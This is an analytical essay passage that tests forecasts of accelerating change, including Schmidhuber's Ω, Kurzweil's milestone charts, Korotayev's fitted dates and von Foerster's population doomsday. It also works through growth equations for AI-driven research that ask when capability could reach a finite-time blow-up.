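| 15 | 13 | Forecast: cheap AI with the power of a human brain |

Dividing by four five times is the same as dividing by 1,024, so Schmidhuber also tells the story in larger steps, each starting roughly a thousand times closer to Ω than the last. The first runs from the Big Bang to the first hominids, the second from the first hominids to the beginning of civilization, and the third from there to a final period of 13 years. He suggests that those 13 years might bring more subjective change than all the earlier periods. The next two turning points would come about three years before Ω and about ten months before it.

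Schmidhuber gives Ω here as 2040 "or so", but his dates imply a slightly later year. He put the last step in the table at about 2030 in 2022, and at about 2029 in the 2025 revision. Adding the 13 years between that step and Ω gives 2043 and 2042. With Ω at 2042, the previous step falls in late 1990, when the web was new. With Ω at exactly 2040, the two steps would fall in 1988 and early 2027. The two-year difference is small for a prediction about all of history, but it matters for checking the next date.

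Schmidhuber writes that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that only quarters seemed to work. He therefore chose the factor after seeing the events. He finds it surprising that the divisions keep coinciding with defining moments, and doesn't offer a mechanism that would make history speed up by a factor of four.

### One event, two dates

The cosmic list does not match every second row of the list based on lifetimes, although taking a quarter is the same as halving twice. The steps are in different places, even for events that appear in both lists.

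| Event | Years before Ω, lifetimes list | Years before Ω, cosmic list |
|---|---|---|
| Humans begin to colonize the world | 40,960 | 52,600 |
| Agriculture and settlements | 10,240 | 13,200 |
| Guns in China | 640 | 823 |
| The web | 40 | 51 |

The cosmic figure is always about 29 percent larger. The two lists would match if Schmidhuber used a lifetime of 103 years instead of 80. The 10 percent error margins don't close the gap, since 10,240 years plus 10 percent is 11,264, while 13,200 minus 10 percent is about 11,850. Archaeologists date the beginnings of farming in the Near East to roughly 11,500 years ago, which is about 12 percent away from both 10,240 and 13,200.

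Because its steps are longer, the cosmic list also omits some events. In 2006 Schmidhuber called writing the most important invention of recorded history, the one that made recorded history possible, but the cosmic list goes directly from agriculture to the Iron Age.

### What he expected for 2015, 2020 and 2030

The dates on the lists from before Schmidhuber drew them up are fitted to known events, and only the later ones are forecasts. In his 2006 talk he distinguishes "trivial" predictions, which extend current trends, from "nontrivial" ones, which anticipate a revolution that hardly anyone expects. His example is the web, which very few people foresaw in 1985. He used the historical pattern to estimate when the next revolution would come, though he could not get its details that way.

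The 2003 list put that revolution in 2015 at the latest. Schmidhuber was confident that "the coming 2015 upheaval (if any)" would involve universal learning algorithms and a search for provably good programs. His model was the Gödel machine, his design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. Neural networks with many layers transformed image and speech recognition in the years around 2012 to 2015, which was arguably a radical change at about the right time, but not the one he described. The advance in image recognition came from feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass in one direction only, and in the same conclusion he had contrasted their "limited" methods with optimal search. He came closer in 2006, when he also recommended recurrent networks such as his own long short-term memory, which companies later used widely for speech. In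 the *Annotated History* he acknowledges that mathematically optimal AI is still not practical and that modern systems rely on suboptimal neural networks.

Schmidhuber once forecast turning points in 2015 and 2020, but his newest list omits both and goes straight from about 1990 to 2029. A supporter could count deep learning as the first and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as the second, but Schmidhuber named neither in advance. He places the roots of today's AI at the step around 1990, crediting work his own team published in Munich in 1990 and 1991.

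Schmidhuber expected the fastest computers to match the brain in raw computing power by 2015. In 2006 he put supercomputers at roughly 1 percent of a brain. The fastest at the time, IBM's BlueGene/L, ran at about 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second, which puts his estimate for the brain at about 2.8 × 10^16. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine in 2015, reached about 3.4 × 10^16, so by his estimate the forecast was almost exactly right.

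His forecast for 2020, that many computers would have substantially more raw power than a human brain, is harder to judge. It holds for supercomputers and the largest machines in data centres, but on Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 bought only about 1/200 of a brain's raw power in 2023. Both hardware forecasts came from Moore's law, so their accuracy does not depend on Schmidhuber's list of turning points.

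Schmidhuber assumed that computers would become about 1,000 times faster for the same money every decade. By 2012 he gave a range of 100 to 1,000 times. In the revised *Annotated History* he writes that computing was 100 times more expensive in 2014 than it is now, a pace near the bottom of that range. If computers improved a hundredfold per decade, they would be about 100,000 times faster in 2031 than in 2006, less than the "at least a million times" he predicted.

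His longer-range figures also conflict with each other. In *New Millennium AI* he expects individual machines to approach the computing power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. In the talk he expects the supercomputers of 2031 to have the power of 10,000 brains. Even if they then improved a thousandfold every decade, they would not match eight billion brains until about 2050.

In the talk, Schmidhuber asked whether practical Gödel machines would by 2030 have started a runaway evolution of "continually self-improving superminds", with more unpredictable revolutions in the final decade before Ω than in all previous millennia. He was more definite about ordinary software, predicting that by 2031 fairly general problem-solvers would surpass most if not all humans in many commercially interesting fields. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with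 it.

Schmidhuber's next step is at about 2029, when, he writes, "many predict that cheap AIs will have a human brain power". He takes only the timing of this forecast from his pattern, and the content from other people. The timing is hardly distinctive either, since Kurzweil's price curve gives about the same date for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000. If such machines arrive on schedule, that will not show whether their arrival is connected to the turning points.

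## Can a list of turning points date the future?

Like Schmidhuber, Kurzweil uses lists of turning points. In *The Singularity Is Near* he presents them as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up since life began, not as the basis for his date of 2045. In both men's lists, the earliest events are much further apart than the latest. History may really be speeding up toward a date, but looking back from the present can by itself make the events on such a list cluster near the end.

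### Kurzweil's milestone charts

The horizontal axis of Kurzweil's main chart, "Countdown to Singularity", gives the number of years between an event and the present, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next, according to his notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*. For example, if a list places the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and the next event, the arrival of cars and radio, 100 years before 2000, the industrial revolution appears at 225 on the horizontal axis and 125 on the vertical one. Kurzweil's own events run from traces of life in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to the computer. They fall roughly along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten.

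Kurzweil knew people might suspect him of picking events to fit the line, so he made another chart from 15 lists by other people. Modis had collected 13 of them for his research on complexity, and the other two were his own.

| Background | Lists |
|---|---|
| Astronomy | Carl Sagan; John Barrow and Joseph Silk; Jean Heidmann |
| Biochemistry | Paul Boyer; David Nelson |
| Human origins | Phillip Tobias; Göran Burenhult; Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar |
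| Institutions and reference works | The American Museum of Natural History; *Encyclopaedia Britannica*; a University of Arizona teaching website; a 1991 symposium on the history of life |
| General accounts of change | Richard Coren; Modis (two lists) |

These lists also produce a fairly straight band of points. The gap after an event can never be longer than the time between that event and the present, because the next event on the list has already happened. It usually isn't a tiny fraction of that time either, because nobody lists two events that occurred a hundred million years ago and only a century apart. In the longer of Modis's lists, with 27 milestones, the gap is always between 34 and 90 percent of the time between the event and the present. Because that percentage varies less than threefold while the times range from fifty years to ten billion, the points have to lie close to a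 straight line on logarithmic axes.

The chart also makes large disagreements look small. Heidmann's list puts the invention of writing 40,000 years ago, and the museum's puts it 6,300 years ago. This sixfold difference is a short distance on an axis that covers ten billion years, so both lists seem to support the same trend.

These axes can't show a future date, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present puts the present infinitely far along the axis and has no place for 2045. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), a blogger extended the line anyway and concluded that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep" rather than 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes is not valid, and that a valid projection needs an ordinary time axis, on which exponential growth can appear as a straight line. He was right about the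 axes, but his milestones form a sharply bent curve on an ordinary time axis, so they don't show the exponential growth he had in mind or support 2045 in particular.

### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber himself gave one of the best arguments against dating the future this way. At the end of *New Millennium AI*, the paper with his 40,000-year list, he imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on three recent breakthroughs. Printing came to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to another 24 years, and history would converge around 1540.

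Schmidhuber suspects that people, and the history books of whole societies, give the same amount of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past the further back they go. The period between two and four lifetimes ago might get as much space as the period between four and eight lifetimes ago, which is twice as long. Important events would then always seem to come faster toward the present, and he suggests this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

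Suppose, for example, that people always remember one great event from 25 years ago, one from 50, one from 100 and so on, doubling the distance each time. The table compares someone who does this in 1525 with someone who does it in 2025.

| Years before the present | Years until the next event | Remembered in 1525 | Remembered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 725 | 1225 |
| 400 | 200 | 1125 | 1625 |
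| 200 | 100 | 1325 | 1825 |
| 100 | 50 | 1425 | 1925 |
| 50 | 25 | 1475 | 1975 |
| 25 | | 1500 | 2000 |

Kurzweil's chart plots the two left-hand columns, which are the same for both people, so both would draw the same line and find that the gaps halve each time. The remaining gaps add up to 25 years, which puts the convergence in 1525 for one person and in 2025 for the other. Yet their lists have no events in common. The person in 2025 has forgotten all three events that the person in 1525 remembers from the preceding hundred years.

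In this example the date of convergence is always the present. Real lists are less regular, so the date can fall some years later, as it does for Schmidhuber's historian. Henry Adams wrote about a law of acceleration in 1904. Korotayev (2018) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Adams tried in 1909 to calculate a date from human history. One version gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, which fits the memory argument, but the other gave 2025.

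Schmidhuber also warns that his own wishes may lead him to find patterns that fit them and overlook others. He was born in 1963, is very interested in witnessing Ω, and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040.

The example shows that a straight line would appear on Kurzweil's chart whether or not history is speeding up, so we can't tell from the line whether it is. The example doesn't rule out acceleration, and hardly anyone would deny that technology changed more in the twentieth century than in the tenth.

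### Fifteen lists made at the same time

Kurzweil argues in his defence that the lists agree even though people with different interests made them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he chose the events himself, but not to Schmidhuber's objection that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and presumably share the same bias. Fifteen people looking back from the late twentieth century will all have more to say about recent times.

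The lists are also not fully independent of one another. Modis built his two lists from the same sources that supply most of the others, so his lists partly repeat those. Tobias's list is a chapter in the book from the 1991 symposium. Modis also supplied exact dates for three of the lists, including Sagan's.

Some points on the chart measure the time from an event to the present, rather than to another turning point. *Britannica*'s list goes from the advent of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, to an entry for the present. The Arizona list goes from early humans, two million years ago, to an entry called "Us". Each of these gaps almost exactly equals the age of the earlier event, so its point fits the general trend very well. But a list with no events in the last two million years is hardly evidence that events are coming faster.

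Memory can't fully explain the early part of the lists, because those events happened before there were people to remember them. They are also selected in another way, since most of the lists follow human ancestry, from animals to mammals, primates, hominids and modern humans. Each group belongs to the one before it, so it must have appeared later, and the groups become narrower closer to the present. A biologist who traced the ancestry of the horseshoe crab as carefully would choose different events and might not find them getting closer together toward the present.

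### Modis expects longer gaps

Kurzweil used Modis's data, but Modis (2012) argues from the same data that the rate of change may soon start to fall. He points out that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would have to contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century. He thought such milestones were already overdue when he wrote.

Modis instead proposes a logistic curve, the S-curve he also proposes for technology in general. On such a curve, milestones come closer together until the midpoint, then further apart. Korotayev reports that Modis places the fastest change around 2000. The gaps after that would roughly mirror the gaps before it, with several decades between the next milestones and eventually centuries.

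The objection about 2025 is strong because it compares the pattern with something that should already have happened, and no list of milestones has anything like that many for one year. However, Schmidhuber says in his talk *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. A historian in 2100 might see several turning points in the 2020s that nobody has yet recognised. Modis's own midpoint has the same weakness, because his latest milestones date from around the time he made the list, and the top of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from its rising half.

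### Panov, Korotayev and a date in the late 2020s

Two Russian researchers have made the most careful case for a real pattern. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a list of about 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, and presented his analysis in November 2003. Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-term history, later compared Panov's list with Modis's.

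Following Panov, Korotayev replaced each gap with a rate. If 125 years pass before the next turning point, the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 turning points per year. He then looked for the curve that fitted the rates best. For Modis's list he found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − year)

This means the next turning point comes after slightly less than half the time remaining until 2029. Around 1829, with 200 years left, turning points would come about once a century, and around the year 29, about once every thousand years. For Panov's list, he found nearly the same formula, with about 1.9 instead of 2.054 and 2027 instead of 2029. Each formula accounted for about 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. An exponential curve fitted Modis's list much worse.

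Korotayev at first had serious doubts about both lists, including their choice of events and many of the dates, but the agreement between them changed his mind. Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists, and Modis entirely on publications in English. Only the origin of life, four billion years ago, has nearly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev concluded that Panov and Modis had found the same law using different events.

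Both men looked back from around the year 2000, although their different sources rule out copying. The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because any list in which each gap is roughly half the time then left before the present will closely follow a formula like this one, as the invented list in the table above does.

The date depends on only a few recent events. Ending the formula in 2129 instead of 2029 makes no visible difference for an event a million years ago. One can use Korotayev's constant to calculate a separate date from each recent gap in Modis's list.

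| Gap | Length | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics and cars | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics and cars to DNA and the transistor | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet | 45 years | 2042 |

The year 2029 is therefore a compromise between very different answers, and billions of years of evolution do little to make it more precise. The date also depends on the method. Panov used a different calculation on his own list and got 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had found 1981 in a similar series. Korotayev warns against taking the close agreement between his dates too seriously and says much of it is coincidence.

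The last milestone in Modis's list is in 1995, and the formula puts the next ones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. As with Schmidhuber's forecasts, a supporter could find something important near each date, but the formula gives no way to decide whether that event is a milestone.

### The population doomsday of 13 November 2026

Forecasts of this kind are easier to test when they concern something people can count. In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

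They started from the usual equation for population growth:

dN/dt = aN

N is the number of people, dN/dt is the rate at which that number grows, and a is the growth per person. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. In many animal populations, a falls as numbers rise because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could protect itself better against nature and a might rise with N. If a is proportional to N, growth is proportional to N², and the population becomes infinite at a definite date.

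To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent on average. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population always doubles in about half of the time that remains before the end. In Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, a data journalist works out what this meant: the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025.

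Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. In the example with memory, the date always moves along with the observer, but here more data brought the estimate closer to a fixed date. One would expect this if the population really had been following such a curve.

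### How well the formula did

The forecast did well for a while. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many projections by demographers. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who followed the debate for decades, published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates.

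| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. IBTimes UK says that the population fell behind it around 1993, while Korotayev says that growth began to depart from the hyperbola in the early 1970s. Both are right, because the first date refers to total population and the second to its growth rate. The real growth rate peaked at slightly over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas the formula required a rate that kept rising and reached 3 percent by 1994. Because the real population was larger than the formula's in 1960, the formula took about two decades to overtake it, even though real growth was already slowing. Anyone who compared only the totals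 in 1987 would have thought the forecast was still on track.

The prediction failed because population growth had come mainly from a fall in deaths. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026), a Greek news article about the prediction, describes how medicine, hygiene and better food supplies allowed more children to survive. Once they did, families began to have fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

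Von Foerster and his colleagues made only a conditional forecast that the population would become infinite. They argued for preventing this by roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought this would need an extraordinarily difficult system of control, which they jokingly named a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate later fell by about half, mostly without such a system.

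The paper itself contained signs that the formula would not work for every period. Extended into the past, it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It may not even describe the whole period covered by the paper's data. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) re-examined estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster than exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending the hyperbolic stage gives 2030, fairly close to the original date, but that stage covers three centuries rather than two thousand years.

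When the day came, Gibbs (2026), in the *Newsweek* article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, asked Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, about the forecast. Cohen said that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, that the exact day was a joke, and that the original paper gives the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The forecast is still wrong with the latest date in that range, the spring of 2032, because the formula, otherwise unchanged, gives a population of more than 30 billion in November 2026.

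### The date as the end of a trend

Korotayev thinks von Foerster made a real discovery, because his date for an infinite population marked roughly when the old pattern of growth would have to end. The pattern did end, about fifty years before that date. Korotayev interprets the dates of 2027 and 2029 from the lists of turning points in the same way. He expects a long slowdown of technology instead of an explosion, and he thinks it began around 1973. Panov also began to study the slowing of scientific and technical progress soon after he calculated his own date.

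Korotayev connects the two kinds of curve through a feedback in which more people means more inventors, and their inventions allow the Earth to support more people. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one turning point and the next, while the gaps between turning points shrank by a similar factor. This would explain why both curves have the same shape during human history, but it can't explain the billions of years before there were any inventors.

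Only one half of the feedback clearly stopped working. Inventions no longer led to larger families, but a population that has stopped growing can still produce more inventors if more of its members are educated and work in research. Machines that could do research would also increase the rate of invention without adding people. Slower population growth is therefore only weak evidence that technical change must slow down too.

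Von Foerster's forecast had better support than the lists of turning points do. He used a countable quantity, included a margin of error and gave a reason for the acceleration, so demographers could identify which part of the reasoning had failed. Schmidhuber doesn't explain why his intervals halve, so nobody can say what would end the halving before 2040.

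## Does either curve reach a vertical asymptote?

Only Schmidhuber's pattern has a vertical asymptote, because its intervals shrink to zero at a particular date, while Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite. Past data cannot show which shape is right, because every recorded value is finite. In the equations, whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

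### From slow growth to a blow-up

Suppose A measures the capability of a technology, and better technology makes it easier to improve the technology further. Economists often write this feedback as

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, that speed rises by about 41 percent if r is 1/2, doubles if r is 1, and quadruples if r is 2.

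Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies this equation as a model of AI that does AI research. A grows more slowly than an exponential if r is below 1, and exponentially if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

For r = 2, the date is easy to find by following 1/A instead of A. Calculus gives the rate of change of 1/A as −(dA/dt)/A², which here equals −k. So 1/A falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. If A starts at A₀,

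1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, and therefore A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

This becomes infinite when t = 1/(kA₀). If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, the blow-up comes after ten years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 had this effect. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then showed that any exponent above 1 produces a blow-up. With k = 0.1 and the same start, the blow-up comes after 100 years for an exponent of 1.1 and after 1,000 years for 1.01. It comes later as the exponent approaches 1, and does not occur when the exponent is exactly 1.

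### The gap between exponential and infinite

Double-exponential growth lies between the two. The simplest equation for it is

dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k log A. This is also the rate at which log A increases, so log A grows exponentially and A grows double-exponentially.

Moravec used 1 + log A instead of log A, which keeps growth from stalling at A = 1, where the logarithm is zero. In the table, every curve starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year.

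| Years | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 2 | A(1 + log A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite | 5.6 |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | | about 10^64 |
| 100 | 36 | about 22,000 | infinite | | a number of 9,566 digits |

After 50 years, the curve in the last column is far ahead of the one for r = 1.1, but only the r = 1.1 curve has an asymptote. A curve has an asymptote if the times A needs to climb through each successive level add up to a finite total, because A becomes infinite once that much time has passed. For A log A, the total grows extremely slowly but has no limit. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor makes the total finite, so the range between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time is very narrow.

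Kurzweil put his singularity inside that zone. In 2003 he discussed these equations with Vinge and Moravec. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his opinion that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify in theory. Kurzweil preferred A log A and used the internet as an example. He assumed that its value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes its total value n log n. Metcalfe's law gives n² instead. If a network grows from a thousand users to a million, its value to each user doubles on Kurzweil's assumption and rises a thousandfold under Metcalfe's law.

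Ord reports that Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, and Kurzweil later argued much the same in his 2005 appendix. This is a good reason to expect that no physical quantity will become infinite, but it gives little reason to prefer a double exponential to a hyperbola before that point, because a double exponential also outgrows a finite world. The formula Kurzweil fitted to computer prices in 2001 implies that by about 2090, $1,000 will buy 10^50 calculations per second, roughly Lloyd's theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer. If a double exponential can describe growth well until it meets a limit, so can a hyperbola. Sandberg makes a similar objection to economists who reject every model in which knowledge becomes infinite. They require the model to hold forever, which is a demanding requirement for a simplified description of a complicated process.

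Sandberg also questions the assumption in Kurzweil's own equations that spending on computing grows exponentially regardless of knowledge. A more knowledgeable economy could presumably afford to spend more. In the numerical case from the section on accelerating returns, computing power at first doubles every three years and spending every thirty, so spending initially grows a tenth as fast as knowledge. If spending keeps that ratio as knowledge growth speeds up, knowledge follows the equation with r = 1.1.

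| Years | Knowledge, if spending grows by itself | Knowledge, if spending grows with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 30 | about 22,000 | about 135,000 |
| 40 | about 4 million | about 160 billion |
| 43.3 | about 29 million | infinite |

After ten years, the two versions are almost impossible to tell apart. Sandberg concludes that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a finite-time singularity. This is slightly too strong, since spending that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would give Kurzweil's preferred equation. But Kurzweil's double exponential does depend on a delicate assumption about how spending grows with knowledge.

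### Intervals that add up to a date

Schmidhuber's pattern needs no equation for capability, because its halving intervals add up to a date, Ω, in 2040. The number of turning points after 1990 becomes infinite at Ω but rises very slowly for most of that period. It reaches one in 2015, three in late 2033 and only ten about eighteen days before Ω.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, arrived at a curve of the same shape for world knowledge, which he called W. He assumed that each discovery multiplies the speed of computers, so that speed equals e^W. While people make discoveries at a steady pace, W grows in a straight line and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers make the discoveries, at a pace proportional to their speed,

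dW/dt = e^W

Each discovery now shortens the wait for the next by a constant factor, just as the interval between Schmidhuber's turning points halves each time. Moravec's equation explains the shortening only after computers have taken over research, so it cannot explain a pattern that began 40,000 years ago.

Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. If speed is proportional to W, W grows exponentially. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to W, total computing power grows with W², and knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date.

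Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, had published a similar model fourteen years earlier. Ord presents it in the simple form that Hutter also uses, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the series ends after four years.

The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more detailed. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and every two years once artificial researchers match the capacity of human ones. He used four quantities:

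- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. It starts at 1, when all its members are human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 would buy the capacity of the whole human community in one year at the starting price.
- a is 0.173, the value that makes x double every four years while c stays at 1.

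Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper:

dc/dt = Rx

(dx/dt)/x = ac

Together these give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

This equation is similar to the case r = 2 because c is squared. Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years.

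He thought ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain might cost $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, R would be 0.1, and the infinite value would follow around 2036 if the necessary software existed. He did not take infinity literally, but predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

His equations leave out diminishing returns. Ord shows how to include them with a standard economic model, in which λ measures how well extra researchers can work side by side and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware and A is its efficiency, then

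r = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 1 and β = 0, researchers never get in one another's way and ideas never get harder to find, so r is 2, as in the simple form of Solomonoff's model. A blow-up requires only that λ exceed β. If each doubling of speed takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the series ends after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much research, every doubling lasts two years and growth is exponential, with no blow-up.

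### The time it takes to go around the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system that helps build its successor has no effect on later progress until people or machines have designed, trained and started using that successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The feedback raises the volume in steps about a tenth of a second long, too short for most listeners to notice. The steps in AI research can take months or years.

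Steps of fixed length remove the asymptote. Suppose dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, so that continuous growth reaches infinity after one year. If A instead grows in one step a year, each step takes it from A to A + A². The values after the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years A has more than 200 digits, but it never becomes infinite.

Generation times can also shrink. Ord proves that capability then becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

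- The generation times, added together without end, have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Capability would pass every finite level if the loops continued forever. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Capability reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold. First, the process must complete infinitely many loops before a definite date, because finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Second, the improvements must not shrink so quickly that capability approaches a ceiling. When both conditions hold, capability passes every level before that date.

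Ord reports that in Moravec's refinement of the Solomonoff model, the loops must shorten, but machines need not double in speed with every generation. The columns in the table below show how long it takes to complete a given number of generations if each requires the same amount of research and the first takes two years.

| Speed of the nth generation, compared with the first | 10 generations | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations | All generations |
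|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 years | 2,000 years | 2 million years | never |
| n times | 5.9 years | 15 years | 29 years | never |
| n² times | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles each time | 4.0 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

A blow-up requires generation times to shrink slightly faster than 1/(n log n). The size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison. In Ord's example, generation times shrink as 1/n and each loop multiplies capability A by 2^A, but no blow-up occurs. If generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, infinitely many loops fit into about 101 units of time, and a blow-up occurs even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to capability.

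If no loop can take less than a week, at most about 520 loops fit into ten years. Even if each one multiplied capability by a trillion, the total increase would be a finite number with more than 6,000 digits.

Doubling time can fall toward zero without producing a vertical asymptote if generation time, the time each loop of improvement takes, stays constant. For example, if every loop takes a year but successive loops multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three. Shrinking doubling times, such as those Kurzweil found in computer prices before 2000, are therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a vertical asymptote.

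In the continuous equations, growth is faster than exponential without becoming infinite only for a narrow range of formulas around A log A. In Ord's model, such growth happens whenever improvements grow fast enough but the loop cannot keep getting shorter. He considers this the default. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects such quick gains to run out if the model itself stays the same. The theorem is certain, but the existence of a minimum loop time is an engineering judgement. It is very plausible, since every experiment and calculation takes some time.

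### Kurzweil's loop and Schmidhuber's intervals

Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves in rounds that get shorter each time. Shorter rounds alone do not guarantee a vertical asymptote, because if the length of the nth round is proportional to 1/n, the total time is still infinite. The theorem is therefore consistent with his statement that growth rates will remain finite. A minimum generation time explains this better than the finite amount of matter in the world, because it would limit growth long before matter ran out.

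It gives less support to Kurzweil's double exponential. If the loop reaches its minimum length and each trip around it multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes an ordinary exponential. The double exponential would continue only if each trip multiplied capability by more than the one before.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity doesn't require either curve to reach a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that AI could speed up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. People would then have to absorb ten years of progress every year, which might well be too fast to follow.

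The halving intervals in Schmidhuber's series have a finite sum, as the Zeno condition requires, but they are times between historical events, not generation times of AI systems. The World Wide Web, for example, did not design the breakthrough that came after it. Events can also come close together without any process getting faster, as when two teams that have each worked for twenty years finish a month apart. Applying the theorem to Ω would require showing that each turning point brings about the next, and Schmidhuber offers no such mechanism.

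A minimum interval between turning points would count against Ω, but it might not show until very late. If the minimum were one year, the intervals could keep halving until the middle of 2038. After that, turning points would come once a year, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

The boundlessness condition raises a separate problem, because a list of turning points does not measure how much change each one brought. Infinitely many turning points could bring a finite amount of change. If each brought half as much as the last, all of them together would bring only twice as much as the first. Ord describes a similar effect in measurements of AI. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent, which is impressive but does not mean infinite intelligence.

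### Where the equations stop applying

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite, and he expects every such model to fail before its asymptote. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down. He said the weakest assumption in his own model was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Until then, the fall had depended on radically new technologies.

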